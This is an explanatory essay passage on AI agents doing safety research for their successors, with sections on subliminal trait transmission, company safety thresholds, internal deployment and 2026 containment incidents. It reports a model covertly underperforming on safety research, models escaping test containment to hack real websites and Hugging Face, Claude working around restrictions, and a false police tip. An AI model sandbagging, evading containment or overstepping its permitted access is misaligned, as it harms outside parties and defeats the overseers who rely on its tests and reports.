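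Poor judgment about safety matters more than poor judgment about capability, because the mistakes are harder to discover. If a new optimizer doesn't work, researchers find out in the next training run. But a successor may behave well for months before a mistake in the argument for its safety matters.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the safety research for the next. The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because they and the people working with them can't find a solution, in which case everyone at least knows that the problem remains. The paper is more concerned with a third possibility, in which the research looks compelling but contains an error that no person or agent notices, so developers wrongly believe that the next generation is safe. Such an error requires no bad intentions,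 so it could also happen with a non-agentic adviser.

Adding more AI reviewers may not help if they share the same blind spots. If each of five reviewers independently misses a certain error 20% of the time, all five will miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if the five are copies of one model, they may all still miss it 20% of the time. Mistakes can also accumulate across generations of AI systems. If each generation has an independent 10% chance of containing a serious undetected error, the chance that at least one of five generations contains one is 41%.

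Mowshowitz (2026) says in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that sabotage is no longer just hypothetical, and warns that sabotage by a misaligned AI could produce a misaligned successor.

Checking a proof can expose an invalid argument no matter who wrote it, as with the spanning tree algorithm. But a proof about a successor's safety would have to start from assumptions about how a trained network behaves, and R and C show how hard such assumptions are to check.

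### Traits that pass through unrelated data

People could miss a fault in a successor even if they read all of its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described how a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

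The effect also occurred with harmful behavior. One teacher model gave harmful answers after training on insecure code, and its student began to give them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. For any input, the teacher's outputs change by roughly J·d, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by η·Jᵀ·J·d, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and d is

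dᵀ(η·Jᵀ·J·d) = η·|J·d|² ≥ 0

Since this can't be negative, copying the teacher on any data moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The calculation doesn't apply if the two start from different weights.

This mechanism can work even if the teacher has no goals or intentions. In any of the three arrangements, a chatbot that writes training data for a successor could pass on its faults, and a person who read every line before approving the data would not see them. Using a chatbot only for ideas is safer in this respect. If it suggests a new optimizer and a researcher writes the code, the successor never learns to copy the chatbot's outputs.

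Developers can also reduce the risk by starting the successor from new random weights, or by using a teacher from a different family of models. They usually make a new version of a chatbot or an agent by continuing to train an existing model, which costs less. Scientist AI would have some protection because its Predictor is trained from scratch and would treat a model's output as a statement from that model. This protection would not help if a new version of the Predictor started from an earlier version's weights and was trained on data that the earlier version generated.

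## Would developers use such systems safely?

In his 2011 emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote that people don't connect software to something that acts until they are "very confident in the safety of doing so". AI companies now connect their systems to their own research every day, so their conduct can be compared with that expectation.

A developer can use the designing system unsafely, for example by giving it access to its successor's code and training data before anyone knows how that system will behave. A developer can also release an unsafe successor, whatever designed it. A company that only asked a chatbot for advice would avoid much of the first danger, but it could still release a dangerous agent built on that advice.

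### What companies have promised

The main promises are in the companies' safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities and the precautions each ability calls for. The first version of Anthropic's framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026.

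The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
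- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is where the race model predicts the most risk-taking. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but doesn't commit to doing so. The first promise is also hard to trigger, because Anthropic would need clear evidence about models that its rivals may be keeping secret.

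AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI, too, may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### When does AI research ability count as dangerous?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI that can do AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two. Most of the thresholds depend either on whether AI could replace researchers or on how much it has sped up progress.

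| Threshold | Replacing people | Speeding up progress | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests, a risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | None | Stronger security |
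| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates | Stronger security and a reviewed safety case, including for large internal deployments |

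Anthropic's doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' output. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. OpenAI's Critical test requires a much greater speedup, with a year of progress taking about ten weeks.

OpenAI's response to its Critical threshold is the strictest on paper. It requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be. Anthropic's response does not include a pause. Crossing its threshold mainly leads to more security and scrutiny, and its stricter recommendations for the whole industry are not commitments.

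### Which models have reached the thresholds?

By August 2026, Anthropic had not judged any of its models to have crossed the threshold, but it had become less confident. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It judged that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers. SiliconANGLE reports that when Anthropic assessed an unreleased system called Model 2 in August, it still considered the threshold unmet but was less sure than before. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

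A newer test measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. These figures come from *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

METR (2026) reviewed the case in Anthropic's February risk report and objected in May that a model could speed up research dangerously even if it fell short of replacing people. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement is consistent with the doubling in the threshold, but that does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the policy also compares the current rate with the fastest earlier stretch of at least three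 model generations and requires signs of further acceleration.

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its definition of the threshold. In July it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, however much slower it would be without AI. For example, suppose the easier ideas have run out and progress would fall to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Half of all progress would then depend on AI, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may continue as it is. Measuring acceleration is sensible, but it misses a company that has come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without speeding up.

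Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. But if companies can rewrite a threshold as they approach it, outsiders learn less from a report that no model has crossed it.

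Outside checks on this ability have also been limited. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only category in GPT-5.5's safety report with no external evaluator, while several outside groups tested the model's biological and hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the one Critical threshold it has had to act on. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of its current models, had reached neither of the company's research thresholds.

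### Would a non-agentic system count?

The speed tests have no criterion for agency. Suppose a company doubled its rate of progress using only fixed loops and a model that helped its researchers predict which experiments would fail. That could satisfy Anthropic's test, since a fixed loop automates research even if people write the procedure. A model that only advises researchers could also reach OpenAI's High threshold, which depends on how much the model helps them.

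A chatbot that needs a person to run every experiment would not meet the tests for replacing people, however good its ideas are, because it cannot replace the whole research staff. It also would not count as OpenAI's superhuman research scientist, which is an agent by definition. A company would therefore probably notice a very capable advisory system only after the system had sped up research. By then, the company may have used its advice to train a successor.

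A speed test also measures the whole company, so someone has to work out what caused the change. This is easy when AlphaEvolve shortens a training run by 1%, but if hundreds of researchers each get somewhat better ideas from a chatbot, the chatbot's contribution is hard to separate from the effect of more staff or computing power.

Anthropic's rules for its risk reports also single out agents. Anthropic must cover an unreleased model if the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those already reported. It automatically includes any model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but would include a non-agentic system only if it judged the system risky enough on other grounds.

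### Why use inside the company matters most

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A system that designs AI can do all its work at this stage. If the company tests the system just before release, the tests come too late to protect the successor that the system has already helped to build.

Anthropic, for example, uses Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but has no plans to release Model 2. The company told Axios that training exploratory models it doesn't intend to release is a standard part of its research. Keeping such a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but its faults can still enter the code and data that go into later models, which customers will use.

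Outsiders can test a public model but must rely on the company for information about an internal one. Anthropic now reviews a model before deploying it internally, and at first it used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed this but noted that the review was much shorter than the one before a public release. It consisted mostly of discussions among key staff and relied largely on tests of earlier versions of the model. He suggested that the main review should perhaps happen before internal deployment, because internal use may be more dangerous than public release.

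A company's safeguards for public users may also fail to cover its own staff and contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. This failure did not require an agent, since a person can ask an unfiltered chatbot for dangerous information. A company that used only non-agentic advisers would still have to control what its staff and contractors could ask.

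### What happened in 2026

In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out during an internal test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company had to explain how the threshold worked (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026)).

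Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic began searching its own test records. According to Mowshowitz, it found 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three in which a model hacked real websites. The earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's explanation of one case. Mythos 5 had recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

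"Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes more cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released a year earlier, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, which the police website marked as spam. "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

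Karnofsky had assumed that a system stays harmless until people decide to connect it to the world. In the hacking incidents, staff gave models tools for what they believed were contained tests. The containment failed, and models attacked real companies or websites although nobody had decided to let them. A chatbot without tools could not have carried out these attacks, so the incidents support his preference for non-agentic systems, but they count against his forecast of how carefully people would use agents.

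Some employees have lost confidence in their companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. "AISN #81" (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

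David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Then in November, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) describes models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had struggled to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and pointed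 out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

These accounts come from people with inside access, but they do not show how common such views are or whether they are right. Employees who resign or talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The companies have reasons to reassure the public, so their replies warrant the same caution.

### Where companies held back

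After the July attack, OpenAI did more than pause training for two weeks. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many experiments with Astra also remained paused until they could move to more secure computers, and safety research moved first. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

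This took time and money that a company concerned only with speed would not have spent. But events happened in the reverse of the order Karnofsky expected. OpenAI had already been running models that could execute code and use tools, and its monitoring did not cover all of those runs. It extended the monitoring after one of its models had attacked another company.

Anthropic has described similar shortcomings. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Between February and August, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while continuing to use Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily.

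A defender of Karnofsky could reply that he meant a system powerful enough to take over the world, and that companies are confident today's models cannot do that. Anthropic's "low" rating does express such confidence, but it rests partly on the models being unable to cause a catastrophe, so it will be harder to maintain as they improve. Karnofsky expected developers to be confident that a system was safe to connect even though it was powerful.

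Greater awareness of the danger has not been enough either. In 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky that the AI developers he had talked to usually didn't know about the safety problems. By 2026 the people petitioning the US government for tools to slow automated AI development included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Clark reports, but their companies continued to automate AI development.

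### What the law reaches

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whether or not they are agents, so it would apply to a leading chatbot used only for advice but not to the small search program that discovered the Lion optimizer.

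But SB 53 sets no limit on how much AI may accelerate research. It mainly requires each company to disclose and follow its own rules, so a company with weak rules has weak obligations. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the code, has a tier for each. Neither list has a separate entry for self-improvement, so a model's ability to do AI research matters mainly because it could lead to loss of control.

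The AI Act also has a gap for internal models, since its obligations apply to models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Regulators could argue that a model like Model 2 is essential to Anthropic's products because it writes code and generates data for the company. If that argument failed, a company could use its strongest model to design the next one, and the Act's duties would not apply until the company released the result.

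Members of Congress proposed stronger rules in late 2026, but none had become law by December 4. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This addresses the danger of releasing an unsafe successor, but a company would not need that approval for a model it never released, even if the model did most of the company's research.

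The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine how a company used a model to design its successor before the successor was finished. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could apply to advice, fixed loops and agents alike, because it concerns the result. Unlike the ban Sanders and Casar proposed, it would not prohibit having a model that can do AI research.

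Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR measured at Anthropic, the company would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in almost three years.
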